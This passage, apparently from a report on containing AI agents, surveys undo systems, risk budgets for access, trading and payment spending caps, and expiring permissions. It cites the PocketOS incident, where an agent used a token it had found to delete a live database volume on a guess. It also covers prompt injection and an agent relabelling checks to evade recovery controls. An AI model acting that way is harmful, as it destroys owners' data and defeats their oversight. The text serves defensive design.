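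Failures are hardest to handle when a step succeeds but its reply gets lost. The car company might have reserved a car just before the connection dropped. A saga that counted T₃ as failed would cancel the flight and hotel and leave the traveller paying for the car. Mohammadi and colleagues reproduced such faults in a simulated online shop, with a 10% chance of a fault on each tool call. Atomix completed 63% of tasks without leaving stray effects, compared with 43% for saga compensation. When they raised the rate to 30% and mixed several kinds of fault, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks and sagas completed two. Restoring the agent's state and running it again completed 16, so Atomix had no clear advantage over that method here, though it did in the email test.

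An agent that runs on a language model may also forget, during a long conversation, what it has already booked. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) therefore stores the bookings outside the model, along with a log of each operation and its compensating action, and a graph of which operations depend on which. If the flight booking fails, the software follows the graph to find the hotel and train bookings it should cancel. Separate agents, each given only a small amount of context, check the work. Chang and Geng report that the system kept plans more consistent than a language model working alone, especially after unexpected changes.

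### Refusing actions that have no inverse

These mechanisms help only if someone sets them up before the agent acts. STRATUS therefore requires every action to have a matching undo operation. It blocks an action that lacks one or replaces it with a recoverable one, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores how reversible a tool call is instead of classing it as reversible or not. A human expert first writes down what can reverse each tool's effects. When an agent proposes a call, POLAR searches these entries for a sequence of steps that would reverse it. An exact inverse scores w, the expert's confidence in the entry, which is above 0 and at most 1. A step that only makes up for the damage scores w × (1 − loss), where the expert sets the loss to reflect something like a cancellation fee. With full confidence and a loss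 of 0.1, the score is 0.9. An irreversible step scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR refuses the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

This gives one answer about each action before it happens, and anyone can look up the reason for a refusal. But the score is only as accurate as the expert's entries, and Kang and colleagues say that finding a sequence does not prove it will work. Using the weakest step as the score also ignores how losses add up. Ten bookings that score 0.9 each also score 0.9 as a group, however large their combined cancellation fees.

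POLAR's results were mixed. Kang and colleagues tested six models on three kinds of customer service, and average task reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stronger models often did worse with POLAR. One of them, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks. This may be because stronger models make fewer mistakes, so refusals prevent fewer errors and block more correct actions. The reward measures how well the agent did its task, not how much harm the refusals prevented.

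### Mostly simulated, and still rare

None of these five systems was tested on a business's live operations.

| System | Where the researchers tested it |
|---|---|
| STRATUS | Emulated cloud systems with planted faults |
| Cordon | A commercial agent program, on workflows written for the test and two standard benchmarks |
| Atomix | A simulated shop, privately hosted copies of websites, and virtual computers; the email test used a real mail connection |
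| SagaLLM | Planning scenarios, such as organising a Thanksgiving dinner |
| POLAR | Simulated airline, retail and telecoms customer service, with a simulated customer |

The wider literature has the same gap. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on reliability, recommends being able to roll back an agent's actions. Excluding agents that run cloud systems, it found only one study with evidence from agent applications in production.

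*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, and calls rollback "the rarest capability" in how they handle what they store. Rollback here includes correcting an agent's memory and the decisions based on it, and dealing with commitments the agent has made to outsiders. Undoing those commitments is probably the hardest part, because it usually needs another company's cooperation. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu et al., 2026) presents a tool for supervising agents that use ordinary apps, and warns that "a checkpoint is not time travel". The tool cannot roll back other companies' apps, so it labels each action by whether the user can reverse it, compensate for it or do neither. In a study with 37 participants, people felt more in control of recovery and trusted the agent more with the tool than in the comparison condition,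 although the agent performed exactly the same in both. That trust would be misplaced if the labels were wrong.

### When undo fails or gets in the way

Undo can fail. The hotel's cancellation service might be down, or the free cancellation period might end before anyone notices the mistake. Chen, Pan and colleagues accept that perfect undo for every change to a cloud system is impractical. Atomix retries a limited number of times and then reports to a human operator what it could not reverse. It also can't guarantee that two held emails will both go out. If the first is sent and the second keeps failing, it can only record which one was sent.

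Sometimes the agent can't tell whether an interrupted action took effect, and so whether there is anything to undo. *UndoBench* (2026) tested a recovery method that checks the outside system before repeating such an action. The method could confirm that a change to a database's structure had gone through, but it couldn't check whether a Slack alert had been sent, so it did not send the alert again. This avoids a duplicate but risks the alert never arriving. Owners can reduce these problems by rehearsing recoveries and treating an action as irreversible until a rehearsal has worked.

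Another objection is that the agent's credentials may also give it access to the backups. As discussed under containment, the answer is to keep the backups outside the agent's failure domain. The same applies to the recovery software, because an agent that could edit Atomix's labels could mark an email as reversible and send it immediately.

Delayed commits can also slow work down. In Cordon's tests, approving every transaction raised the average task time by 22.7%, from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. Each task needed only one approval, far fewer than one per tool call, but the delay would be much longer than six seconds if the approver were away from their desk. Rejecting risky transactions cut the average to 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped earlier. Atomix reduces waiting by making agents queue only when they use the same resource, though an agent that hangs can still hold up the others until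 it times out.

A larger problem arises when the agent needs the result of an action that the software is holding. Atomix tells the agent that an email is queued, but the agent can't get a reply until the email is sent. The owner then has to divide the task into smaller transactions and let the email go before the rest is finished, when a later step could still fail. Recovery therefore works best for tasks whose irreversible steps come at the end.

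### What a recovery rule would have changed at PocketOS

At PocketOS, a recovery rule would have allowed someone to delete the volume through Railway's dashboard, which gave the customer 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but would have blocked the agent's command, which deleted the same volume immediately. Under STRATUS's version, the software would have either refused the command or moved the data to a backup volume, from which Crane could have restored the database soon after noticing it was gone, without waiting for Railway.

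The rule would also have had to be enforced in the right place. Atomix covers only the calls that pass through its own software, and the PocketOS agent sent its command straight to Railway with a token it had found. Cordon blocks network access by default, which might have stopped the command, but not if PocketOS had allowed connections to Railway for the agent's work in staging. A delay on Railway's own servers, where Railway added one after the incident, covers every caller and token. Such a delay would have worked even if the agent had mistaken the live volume for a staging one.

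## Risk budgets, or pricing access and capping the total

A leak can't be undone once an outsider has read the secret document, so an organisation has to decide beforehand who may read what. Usually it either grants or refuses access. Some computer scientists have proposed charging each access against a budget instead, with riskier accesses using up more of it. This consequence budget caps the harm that someone may risk in a given period. Its inventors had human staff in mind, mainly in intelligence and finance, but nobody could list in advance what those staff would need, and the same is true of an open-ended agent.

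### The JASON report

In December 2004, JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, reported on the 1940s-era system for classifying national security information. According to The Washington Times (2004), the panel found the clearance process so slow that large numbers of troops could not, in practice, get clearance. People worked around the rules. Some gave documents too low a classification so they could carry them between meeting sites. In Iraq, the military treated pictures from Predator drones as unclassified and protected them with improvised practices.

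A strict rule that people evade can be worse than a looser one that they follow, because nobody counts the exceptions. The military had no record of the total risk from these workarounds, and the panel complained that the system offered no way to adjust the balance between security and operational needs.

JASON's alternative was to decide how much risk the country could accept, then share information until the risk reached that level. Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) quotes the panel's suggestion that the nation could tolerate losing X secret and Y top secret documents a year, where X and Y must be above zero because every operation carries some risk. Reason's *Open-Source National Security* quotes the panel calling the minimisation of risk "the wrong metric". The panel's examples of people who needed more access included police officers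 and firefighters, who had a role in preventing terrorism but had seen almost no national intelligence.

Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007), in *Trading in Risk*, describe JASON's plan as three phases. The organisation measures the risk of each kind of access, caps the risk it will take with any one document, and then caps the total risk by issuing a limited number of tokens that people spend on access. One token represents the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance view one document, on screen only, for one day. A paper copy would require more tokens because it is easier to pass on. But Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007) point out in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* that JASON gave no mathematical method for calculating how many tokens an access should require.

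Secrecy News noted that JASON also did not consider how secrecy serves the interests of government agencies, or what obstacles its plan would face. J. William Leonard, who ran the federal office that oversees classification, broadly agreed with the criticism but saw a vast difference between the battlefield and the Washington bureaucracy.

### How Fuzzy MLS sets a price

Cheng and colleagues, who worked at IBM and the Department of Defense, supplied a method called Fuzzy MLS. MLS stands for multi-level security, the traditional system in which a person may read a document only if their clearance is at least as high as the document's level and they are cleared for its subject category. Cheng and colleagues treat this rule as a crude forecast that puts the probability of a leak at 0 for people who pass the test and at 1 for everyone else. Fuzzy MLS uses the values in between and takes five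 steps to calculate the risk of letting someone read a document.

1. **Damage.** Each level of sensitivity stands for a multiple of the damage at the level below. If the multiple is 10, a leaked document of level o does 10ᵒ units of damage.
2. **Temptation.** The chance of a deliberate leak depends on a temptation index, TI = 10^(o − s) / (m − o), where s is the reader's clearance level and m is a number above the highest document level. The index rises with the document's sensitivity and falls with the reader's clearance. An S-shaped curve, P₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(TI − mid))), turns it into a probability. The settings k and mid control how steep the curve is and where it reaches 50%.
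3. **Accidents.** P₂ is the chance that the reader lets something slip, minus the chance that the organisation accepts because the reader needs the information for their job.
4. **Total probability.** P = P₁ + P₂ − P₁P₂, which is the chance of at least one kind of leak if the two are independent.
5. **Risk.** The risk is P multiplied by the damage, also called the expected loss.

The organisation then sets two risk boundaries, one soft and one hard. Access with a risk below the soft boundary is free. Between the two, the system allows access but adds safeguards, such as closer auditing, and charges the person for the part of the risk above the soft boundary. Each person has a limited line of risk credit for these charges, much like a credit card. The system refuses any access above the hard boundary, however much credit the person has left.

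For example, suppose an employee has clearance level 3, needs the documents for work (so P₂ = 0), and has a credit line of $5,000 a month. The soft boundary is $500 and the hard boundary is $10,000. The paper's sample settings (m = 11, k = 1, mid = 3) give the following results.

| Document level | Damage if leaked | Probability of a leak | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1,000 | 5.3% | $53 | Free |
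| 4 | $10,000 | 17.2% | $1,720 | Allowed, for a charge of $1,220 |
| 5 | $100,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly $100,000 | Refused |

The traditional rule would refuse access to level 4 documents, but Fuzzy MLS lets the employee read four a month for a total charge of $4,880.

The best argument for pricing access is that the person doing the work usually knows most about what each access is worth. Cheng and colleagues imagine a hedge fund manager who sometimes places a huge bet on a single stock and needs detailed information about it first. Clearance for every stock would expose most of the firm's secrets, but without any clearance the manager would see only sanitised reports. With a budget, the manager can open the files on any stock without waiting for approval, but can't open them all. The firm logs each exception, so it can compare what the manager achieved with the risk taken, then raise or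 lower the credit line. It can also move the boundaries to widen access during a market crisis and narrow it afterwards.

In the IBM prototype, buying access to one item does not open others at the same level, because the software makes a separate copy of the information and attaches a unique label to it.

### Whether the credit lines cap the total

Under the charging rule that Cheng and colleagues propose, the organisation's total risk can exceed the sum of all the credit lines, although they state that it is always below that sum. The first $500 of each document's risk is free, so the employee in the example can read four level 4 documents, with a risk of 4 × $1,720 = $6,880, on a $5,000 credit line. If the employee also reads 100 level 3 documents, they add $5,340 of risk at no charge. The total of $12,220 is more than twice the credit line.

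More generally, the risk of an access can exceed its charge by at most the soft boundary, s. So if someone with a credit line of B makes N accesses,

total risk ≤ B + N × s.

The organisation can cap this only if it also limits N. An employee might read a few hundred documents a month, but an agent could read that many in minutes.

The prototype ran in System S, an IBM system for analysing large flows of data. It was stricter than the proposal because it deducted the whole risk from the user's budget instead of just the part above a soft boundary. Under this rule, the employee could read two level 4 documents for $3,440, or 93 level 3 documents for about $4,970, and the calculated risk would never exceed the credit line. The drawback is that routine work also uses up the budget.

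Even then, the budget caps the expected loss, not the worst possible loss. If the employee sells all 93 documents, the firm loses $93,000. A 5.3% chance of that has the same expected loss as 93 small, unrelated risks, which would usually lose the firm a few thousand dollars. The budget treats the two cases alike, though only the first might ruin a small firm. Cheng and colleagues leave to future work the idea of also using the variance of the loss, or how widely it could differ from the average. They also mention that documents can reveal more together than separately. One remedy they are exploring is to give each document a small probability of belonging to a higher level, so that reading many of them costs about as much as reading one document from that level.

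### Getting the prices right

Mislabelling a document by one level makes a large difference to its price. If somebody marks a level 4 document as level 3, its calculated risk falls from $1,720 to $53, and reading it becomes free.

The probabilities are less certain still. With the sample settings, even the most trusted reader has a 4.7% chance of leaking the least sensitive document, or about one leak for every 21 documents read, a rate no intelligence agency could work with. Cheng and colleagues call such numbers guesses, to be tuned with experience, and require only that an access more likely to end in misuse gets a higher probability. That is enough to rank accesses from safest to riskiest but not to add up their risks, because a total in dollars means something only if the individual amounts are roughly right.

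Molloy and colleagues reply that all access control rests on guesses about risk, and that a fixed supply of tokens limits the damage even if the prices are wrong. They are right about the guessing, since anyone who grants a permission is guessing too. But a fixed supply limits only the number of tokens spent. If every price is ten times too low, staff who stay within a budget of $1 million will take on $10 million of risk. Wrong prices are still better than wrong permissions in one way, because the organisation can correct them gradually by comparing predicted losses with actual ones. This works only if enough leaks occur and someone detects them.

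### Trading in risk

Someone must also decide how to divide the budget. If managers give everyone an equal share, some people will run out while others have tokens they don't need. Cheng and colleagues suggested letting staff buy and sell risk, and Molloy and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation. Each simulated employee had a queue of documents that would bring some benefit and might cause some damage. When managers handed out the tokens in advance, employees used only about 15% of the risk budget, because many had too few tokens for any useful access and couldn't get more from colleagues. With an auction, employees used about 92% to 95% as much of the budget as they would have under an ideal allocation.

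Leaving part of a risk budget unused can be fine, because it means less harm was risked. Molloy and colleagues therefore also measured gains and losses. A simplified version of traditional MLS produced more benefit than the auction, but it also caused much more harm and produced less benefit relative to the risk it took. They also found that an organisation should stop issuing tokens once the next one is expected to do more harm than good, even if it could tolerate more risk. This qualifies JASON's advice to raise risk to the tolerable maximum.

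We can learn little about pricing from the simulation. Molloy and colleagues had no real data on leaks, so they made up the risks, and they kept each estimated risk within one standard deviation of the true one. They also assumed that the benefit to one employee had no connection with the benefit to another. Under those assumptions, the hard boundary removed the longest tail of heavy losses, though it did not guarantee a net gain.

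Other designs set prices differently. In MarketNet, each part of a computer network sets the prices of its own resources and the budgets of the clients that use them. An attacker who takes over a client can spend only that client's budget, and software looks for break-ins by watching for unusual flows of currency. Budget-aware role-based access control keeps the roles that many companies already use, but a person's role determines the price of each permission instead of whether it is granted. Permissions that belong to the role have low prices and others have higher ones, so a nurse could open an unusual record in an emergency but would not have the budget to open thousands.

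### How people respond to a budget

Liu, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Risk-Based Access Control*, argue that charging for risk discourages people from risky accesses that their work requires. An employee might, for example, keep their own risk score low by leaving a file unopened, and the company might lose a contract because of it. Liu and colleagues instead designed incentives for people to take precautions, such as extra steps to protect the information. Their method doesn't need an accurate estimate of the risk of each access, and they report that experiments with human subjects confirmed its predictions.

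Some evidence also suggests that people can learn to use an internal market. Molloy and colleagues cite experiments by Intel and MIT in which plant managers and sales representatives traded the right to use chip factories. Allocation efficiency rose from 86.6% to 99% by the third round. But a manager who buys factory time soon finds out whether the deal was good, whereas a leak may stay hidden for years.

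A budget's reset date can also distort decisions. If unused risk credit expires at the end of the month, an employee with $3,000 left on the 30th has no reason to save it and may open files out of curiosity. Another employee may have spent everything by the 10th and be unable to respond to an emergency. Letting people carry credit over removes the incentive to use it up before it expires, but allows them to save for one very damaging purchase. Molloy and colleagues suggest charging people who hold many tokens more for access.

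They rely mainly on pay to keep traders honest. In one scheme, an employee's pay is

base salary + α × (market profit) − κ × (market profit − predicted profit)²

where α and κ are positive. Market profit includes the value to the employer of the information that the employee bought. Suppose a spy buys access to documents for a foreign government. The spy must either predict a large benefit to the employer, which never appears, or admit to expecting little from an expensive purchase. Either way, the records give an auditor a reason to investigate. Molloy and colleagues accept that a large enough bribe would outweigh the loss of pay, which leaves detection as the remaining defence.

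### Open access and later audits

If detection is so important, an organisation could drop the prices, let people open whatever they think they need, record everything, and punish misuse afterwards. Some hospitals do this for emergencies, so that the system never refuses a doctor who is trying to save a life. The doctor can open the record of another doctor's patient by giving a reason, which a reviewer checks later.

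Cheng and colleagues note that people with high clearances are responsible for most leaks of classified information, which is a good argument for relying on audits. These people pass any check made before access is granted, so only a check on what they did with the information could catch them. Fuzzy MLS includes audits for this reason, alongside measures such as slowing the flow of information to a user.

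Audits prevent misuse only if people fear them. Someone who would gain g from a misuse, has a probability d of being caught, and would then lose F has a reason to behave if

d × F > g.

If an employee could sell a client list for $10,000 and auditors catch one thief in 20, the penalty must be equivalent to losing more than $200,000 to deter the theft. Audits do not deter someone who is about to leave the country, and they reduce honest mistakes only to the extent that people can avoid them by taking care. They also come too late to protect a patient or client whose secrets are already out. Open access therefore suits places where misuse is easy to spot and a single case does little harm. Pricing access also limits how much one person can do before an audit.

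### When the spender is an AI agent

Cheng and colleagues gave risk budgets only to people. The programs in System S followed the traditional rules and could never read anything above their level, because a faulty program might pass secret information to someone who should not have it. Giving an AI agent a risk budget therefore reverses that decision.

System S did have a component that worked somewhat like an agent. A user typed a question, such as how a stock would move over the next month, and stated the most risk they would accept for an answer. A program called the Planner combined data sources and analysis methods into several plans, each with a calculated risk, and the user picked one. An owner could similarly give an AI agent a risk cap for each task. The agent could choose its own steps within the cap, and the owner would not need to know in advance which files it would read.

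The parts of the scheme that depend on human motives don't carry over to agents. An agent has no debts that might tempt it to sell secrets, so the temptation index doesn't measure its risk, and it has no salary to lose, so the threat of an audit won't deter it. It may do harm because it misunderstood the task or followed a planted instruction. The owner can still use audits to find such failures and then change the agent or its instructions. A person supervising an agent might also be more careful if the agent's charges counted against their own budget.

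An agent may be less likely to use up leftover credit at the end of the month, since it has no obvious reason to spend credit it doesn't need, though this depends on its training and instructions. If an owner rewards an agent only for finishing tasks, the agent has no reason to choose a $50 method over a $500 one when the budget covers both.

Prices for agents should depend less on a fixed clearance and more on what the agent has just read, because the same model is riskier after it opens a stranger's web page. An owner can also test an agent thousands of times, which nobody can do with an employee. At the success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% in the prompt injection competition that Muruaga cites, an attack that could leak a $10,000 document has an expected loss of $50 to $850. These figures have a better basis than a guess about someone's character, although real attackers may be more skilled or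 may try more often.

An agent's speed makes the soft boundary much more dangerous. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 accesses in a day, each with a risk of $5. With a soft boundary of $500, every access is free, yet the total risk is $50,000. An owner should therefore charge agents the full risk of every access, as the IBM prototype did with its users. Copies of the agent should also share one budget, for the same reason that Muruaga's sub-agents would need a shared count.

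A market for risk might not need clever traders. In Molloy and colleagues' simulation, employees bid at random but never traded at a loss, a strategy that earlier economic experiments had found to be about as efficient as human trading. An agent could easily follow this strategy. But to know what counts as a loss, it must estimate how much an access will help its owner, and a planted instruction could inflate that estimate. Comparing the predicted benefit with the actual one would still expose a compromised agent, though perhaps only after it had spent its tokens.

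Applying the method to actions other than reading requires different probabilities. At PocketOS, for example, the main risk in deleting a storage volume was choosing the wrong one. Suppose a test volume is worth $100, the live one is worth $1 million, and there is a 2% chance of confusing them. The expected loss is about $20,100, so a hard boundary of $10,000 would have blocked the deletion. But if the agent had calculated the price itself, it would have arrived at $100, because it said it had guessed that the deletion would stay within staging. The price would have given protection only if software outside the agent had set it by checking what the volume contained.

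## Limits in money, from trading rules to agents that shop

A spending limit, unlike a risk budget, doesn't depend on a guess about how likely a leak is. Software can read the amount of a payment or stock order before sending it, and can add up the amounts. Limits on consequences should therefore work best where the harm is a sum of money. American stockbrokers have had to use such limits since 2011, and payment companies are now building them for AI agents.

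### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated after SMARS went wrong, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

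The old code, Power Peg, used a counter to stop trading once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight set out to replace Power Peg with new code on eight servers, and it reused Power Peg's on-switch for the new code. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, orders carrying the switch reached that server and started Power Peg, which kept trading because it no longer had a working counter.

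SMARS sent millions of orders to the market while handling 212 customer orders. Knight traded 397 million shares in about 45 minutes. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and having to buy back about $3.15 billion of others it had sold. It lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

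Knight already had a limit that might have prevented most of this. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million cap on its total position, but Knight had not connected the cap to the software that sent orders. Senior staff could see the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the cap, raised no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. If the position grew at a steady rate, it rose by about $2.5 million a second and passed the cap in less than one second, too fast for a person to react. Knight's final loss was about 7% of the position, and the same percentage loss on a $2 million position would have been $140,000.

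An automatic stop at $2 million might have interrupted ordinary business, because the account also held positions from other sources. The stop would also have had to count orders that Knight had sent but exchanges had not yet filled. The SEC found that Knight's position limits did not count these orders.

### Checks before an order leaves the firm

The SEC had adopted a rule against such failures in November 2010. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), known as the market access rule or Rule 15c3-5, requires a broker to have controls reasonably designed to reject an order before it reaches the market if the order:

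- would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- exceeds limits on price or size, either alone or together with other orders over a short period;
- looks like a duplicate.

The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these financial controls, review them at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify them. The rule lets the broker set the size of each limit. It also requires brokers to restrict trading systems to approved people and accounts, so the limits on harm supplement restrictions on access.

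A firm-wide limit, like containment, also covers faults that nobody foresaw. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices. Knight fixed that desk's system without checking whether other systems could send mistaken orders. A capital limit on the whole firm would have applied to both the test-data error and the Power Peg failure.

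Knight failed when the rule had been in force for just over a year, and paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The case is strong evidence that a limit does nothing if the software sending the orders can ignore it, but weaker evidence that properly connected limits work, because mistakes that a limit stops early seldom lead to public investigations.

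### What Dots and payment protocols can limit

In November 2026, OpenAI gave Dots, its personal AI agents, a way to pay in online shops. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agent never sees the user's card details, and every purchase requires a security check. Steele reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves with a fingerprint or face scan. The user can therefore refuse any purchase, but cannot give a Dot a budget to spend unattended through the wallet. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, which would reduce approval fatigue and make the limits far more important.

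Payment protocols already set out how agents could buy things unattended. The best documented is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in 2025 and later donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000.

1. The user approves the conditions on a screen run by ordinary code, with no language model involved. This produces an open mandate, a digitally signed record of what the agent may buy and pay.
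2. When the tickets go on sale, the agent signs a closed mandate for that particular purchase.
3. The merchant checks that the purchase meets the user's conditions, and the payment companies check the payment.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also requires ordinary code to perform these checks, because it treats the agent as a potential attacker. It recommends that an open mandate last no longer than the agent needs to finish the task.

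AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a user can set: the amount of a payment, the merchants, the cards and the dates, and for repeated payments also the frequency, the number and the total. In one example, the agent may pay a single merchant up to $200 within an hour, and it spends $199. Implementers will have to be careful with units, because the specification defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents but gives it as 100.50 in another example. Software that read cents as dollars would turn the $200 cap, written as 20000, into $20,000.

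A simpler method is to give the agent a payment token that works once. Agentic Commerce's *Delegate payment* describes how the Agentic Commerce Protocol does this, giving each token a maximum amount, a currency, a merchant, a checkout session and an expiry time. Someone who stole a $100 token for one shop could not spend it at another. Small allowances still add up, so the issuer also has to limit how many tokens it hands out.

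Caps for each merchant add up in the same way. The payments company Dakota therefore lets an owner add a payee to an agent's list only if the agent also has an overall limit.

### Sixty-three overruns and their causes

Agents can run up large bills without buying anything, because AI model providers usually charge for the text a model reads and writes. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which an agent cost its owner more than intended, drawn from public bug reports on 21 open-source projects. It adds 47 related reports, mostly about missing budget controls, and sorts all 110 by cause.

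| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The agent kept retrying a step | 27 |
| The software hid or miscounted costs | 22 |
| The agent sent more and more text to the model | 13 |
| Data storage multiplied the cost | 13 |
| The software had no usable budget control | 12 |
| An agent split work among sub-agents that overspent together | 11 |
| The software silently ignored a setting | 6 |
| Images or other media inflated the cost | 6 |

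These counts are rough, because two people who independently sorted the reports agreed only moderately on the causes. The most expensive case cost one user about $2,150. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code because of a loop in how it condensed long conversations. Khan chose projects partly because they had budget options or complaints about overspending, so the catalogue shows that such failures recur but not how common they are.

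A spending cap can limit the loss whatever the cause, provided it measures money and takes effect before the money is spent. Khan tested several tools on a task that made an agent retry repeatedly. Tools that limited the number of steps overshot the cap by as much as 1,395%, because steps vary in cost. Others added up the money after each call to the model, so they detected overspending only after the call that caused it. Khan's own software set money aside before each call and never exceeded the cap.

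### Reserving the maximum first

Hotels use the same method when they put a hold on a guest's card at check-in and work out the bill later. An agent's software needs it because several actions can be under way at once.

Suppose two agents share a $500 travel budget. One is buying a flight that will cost at most $300 and the other a hotel room that will cost at most $280. With a naive check, both can pass:

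1. The software checks the flight against the budget, finds $500 left and approves it.
2. Before the flight payment goes through, it checks the hotel, also finds $500 left and approves it.
3. The flight costs $290 and the hotel $260, for a total of $550.

Each check was correct when the software made it. If the software had reserved $300 for the flight at the first step, only $200 would have been left at the second check, and the software would have refused the hotel. After the flight was bought for $290, the software would have released the other $10, leaving $210 for a cheaper room.

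In general, let B be the budget, S the money already spent, and H the money reserved for unfinished actions. The software allows a new action with a maximum cost of r only if

S + H + r ≤ B

and it adds r to H in the same step, so that no other check can come in between. When it learns the true cost, c, it subtracts r from H and adds c to S. If c is never more than r, settling an action can't increase S + H, so the total stays within B.

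Khan tested the naive version with three agents that shared a cap of 60 units and made simultaneous calls costing 23 units each. In each of 30 trials, all three calls passed the check and the agents together spent 69 units. When the software reserved 31 units per call and handled one reservation at a time, no trial exceeded the cap.

An AP2 implementation could still make this mistake. AP2's budget rule adds a payment to the running total after approving it, so a payment company that handles two requests at once must check the budget and update the total in a single step. AP2 also forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt, but a compromised agent could ignore that instruction.

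Reserving the maximum leaves some of the budget unused. In Khan's test with reservations, only one of the three calls went ahead, because two reservations would have come to 62 units, even though the two calls would have cost 46. Khan's default estimates reserved about six times the true cost on average, so an owner would set aside $3,000 a day to cover $500 of spending. Asking the model provider to count the text precisely brought the reservation close to the true cost, but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call.

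The method also fails if the true cost can exceed the reservation. Khan warns that this can happen with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual output limit does not cover. Khan therefore recommends relying mainly on the provider's own reasoning limits. Fixed-price purchases are easier because the seller states the total in advance.

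A lost reply complicates undo and also prevents the software from settling an action. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that marks such an outcome as unknown. The owner should keep the money reserved until the outcome is known, since the payment may have gone through. Payments scheduled for later also need a reservation, and Dakota counts each one against the budget for the period in which it is due.

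### What a cap on payments misses

This accounting covers only the money that leaves an account, which may be a small part of what an agent commits its user to. Suppose a user caps an agent at $100 a month, and the agent accepts a $1 trial that turns into a two-year contract at $60 a month. Only $1 counts toward the cap at first, although the contract commits the user to $1,440. The cap may block later payments, but the user would still owe the money because the contract would remain in force. Software could count the whole commitment at the start if the seller stated it in a standard format, but many contracts state these terms only in prose.

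An agent can also give up something valuable without spending more. A $300 refundable ticket and a $300 non-refundable one use the same amount of the budget, but only the second loses the user money if the trip is cancelled. ChatGPT Wallet preserves the card's protections for eligible disputes. If an agent paid by bank transfer instead, the user might lose those protections, even though both payments would count the same towards a spending cap.

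Liability can be larger still. An agent might spend $20 on an advertisement that makes a false claim about a competitor, and the competitor might sue for far more. A payment limit would not stop the agent from publishing the same claim for free.

Even at Knight, the trading loss didn't include all the harm. Knight's orders made up more than half of the trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%, and some other investors got worse prices as a result. An automatic position limit would have reduced this harm too, because it came from the same orders as the loss. But an agent's contracts and public statements often involve no payment, so an owner has to restrict them separately or find another way to charge for them.

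## Keeping least privilege and making it temporary

The strongest argument for keeping least privilege is that a server can check exactly whether an agent has a right before acting, while a limit on harm depends on a forecast. For example, an owner who doesn't want an agent to publish advertisements can withhold the right to publish without estimating what a lawsuit would cost.

No fixed list suited all three of the coding assistant's tasks, but the list can change between tasks. The owner could add the right to change code when the agent starts on the failing build, and withdraw it once the build works. The server would always have an exact list to check.

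### Rights that expire

This idea has wide support. In May 2026, Singapore organised an international meeting on AI safety that led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents. AI companies, government institutes and academics contributed to them. One principle is a form of least privilege in which an agent's rights fit its current task and change with it. The guidance also recommends ways to roll back important actions, so its contributors saw no need to choose between limiting rights and limiting harm.

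Microsoft advises companies to give each agent a small permanent role, add rights for a limited time when a job requires them, and remove them automatically when the job ends. It says companies often give an agent a read-only role, then grant broader rights than it needs when they want it to fix the problems it finds. It also warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice, and that several roles can be dangerous together even if each is reasonable.

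Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* is more specific. It recommends credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes and a permission boundary, which is a maximum that an agent can't exceed even if somebody changes its ordinary permissions. It also recommends that the company check every three months for permissions the agent hasn't used and remove them.

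Neither company reports how much harm these measures prevent, and both sell cloud services that include the tools for them. But expiry could have helped at PocketOS. If Railway's tokens had expired after an hour, the one the agent found would probably no longer have worked.

### Progent

Somebody still has to decide which rights each task needs, and asking the user every time would defeat the purpose of having an agent. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to make these decisions and ordinary software to check the changes the model proposes.

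A Progent policy is a list of rules about tools and the arguments passed to them, such as the recipient of a message. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent reads anything from outside, and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

Progent then compares the old and new policies with a solver, a program that settles questions of logic. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

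A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing the old policy did not. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval.

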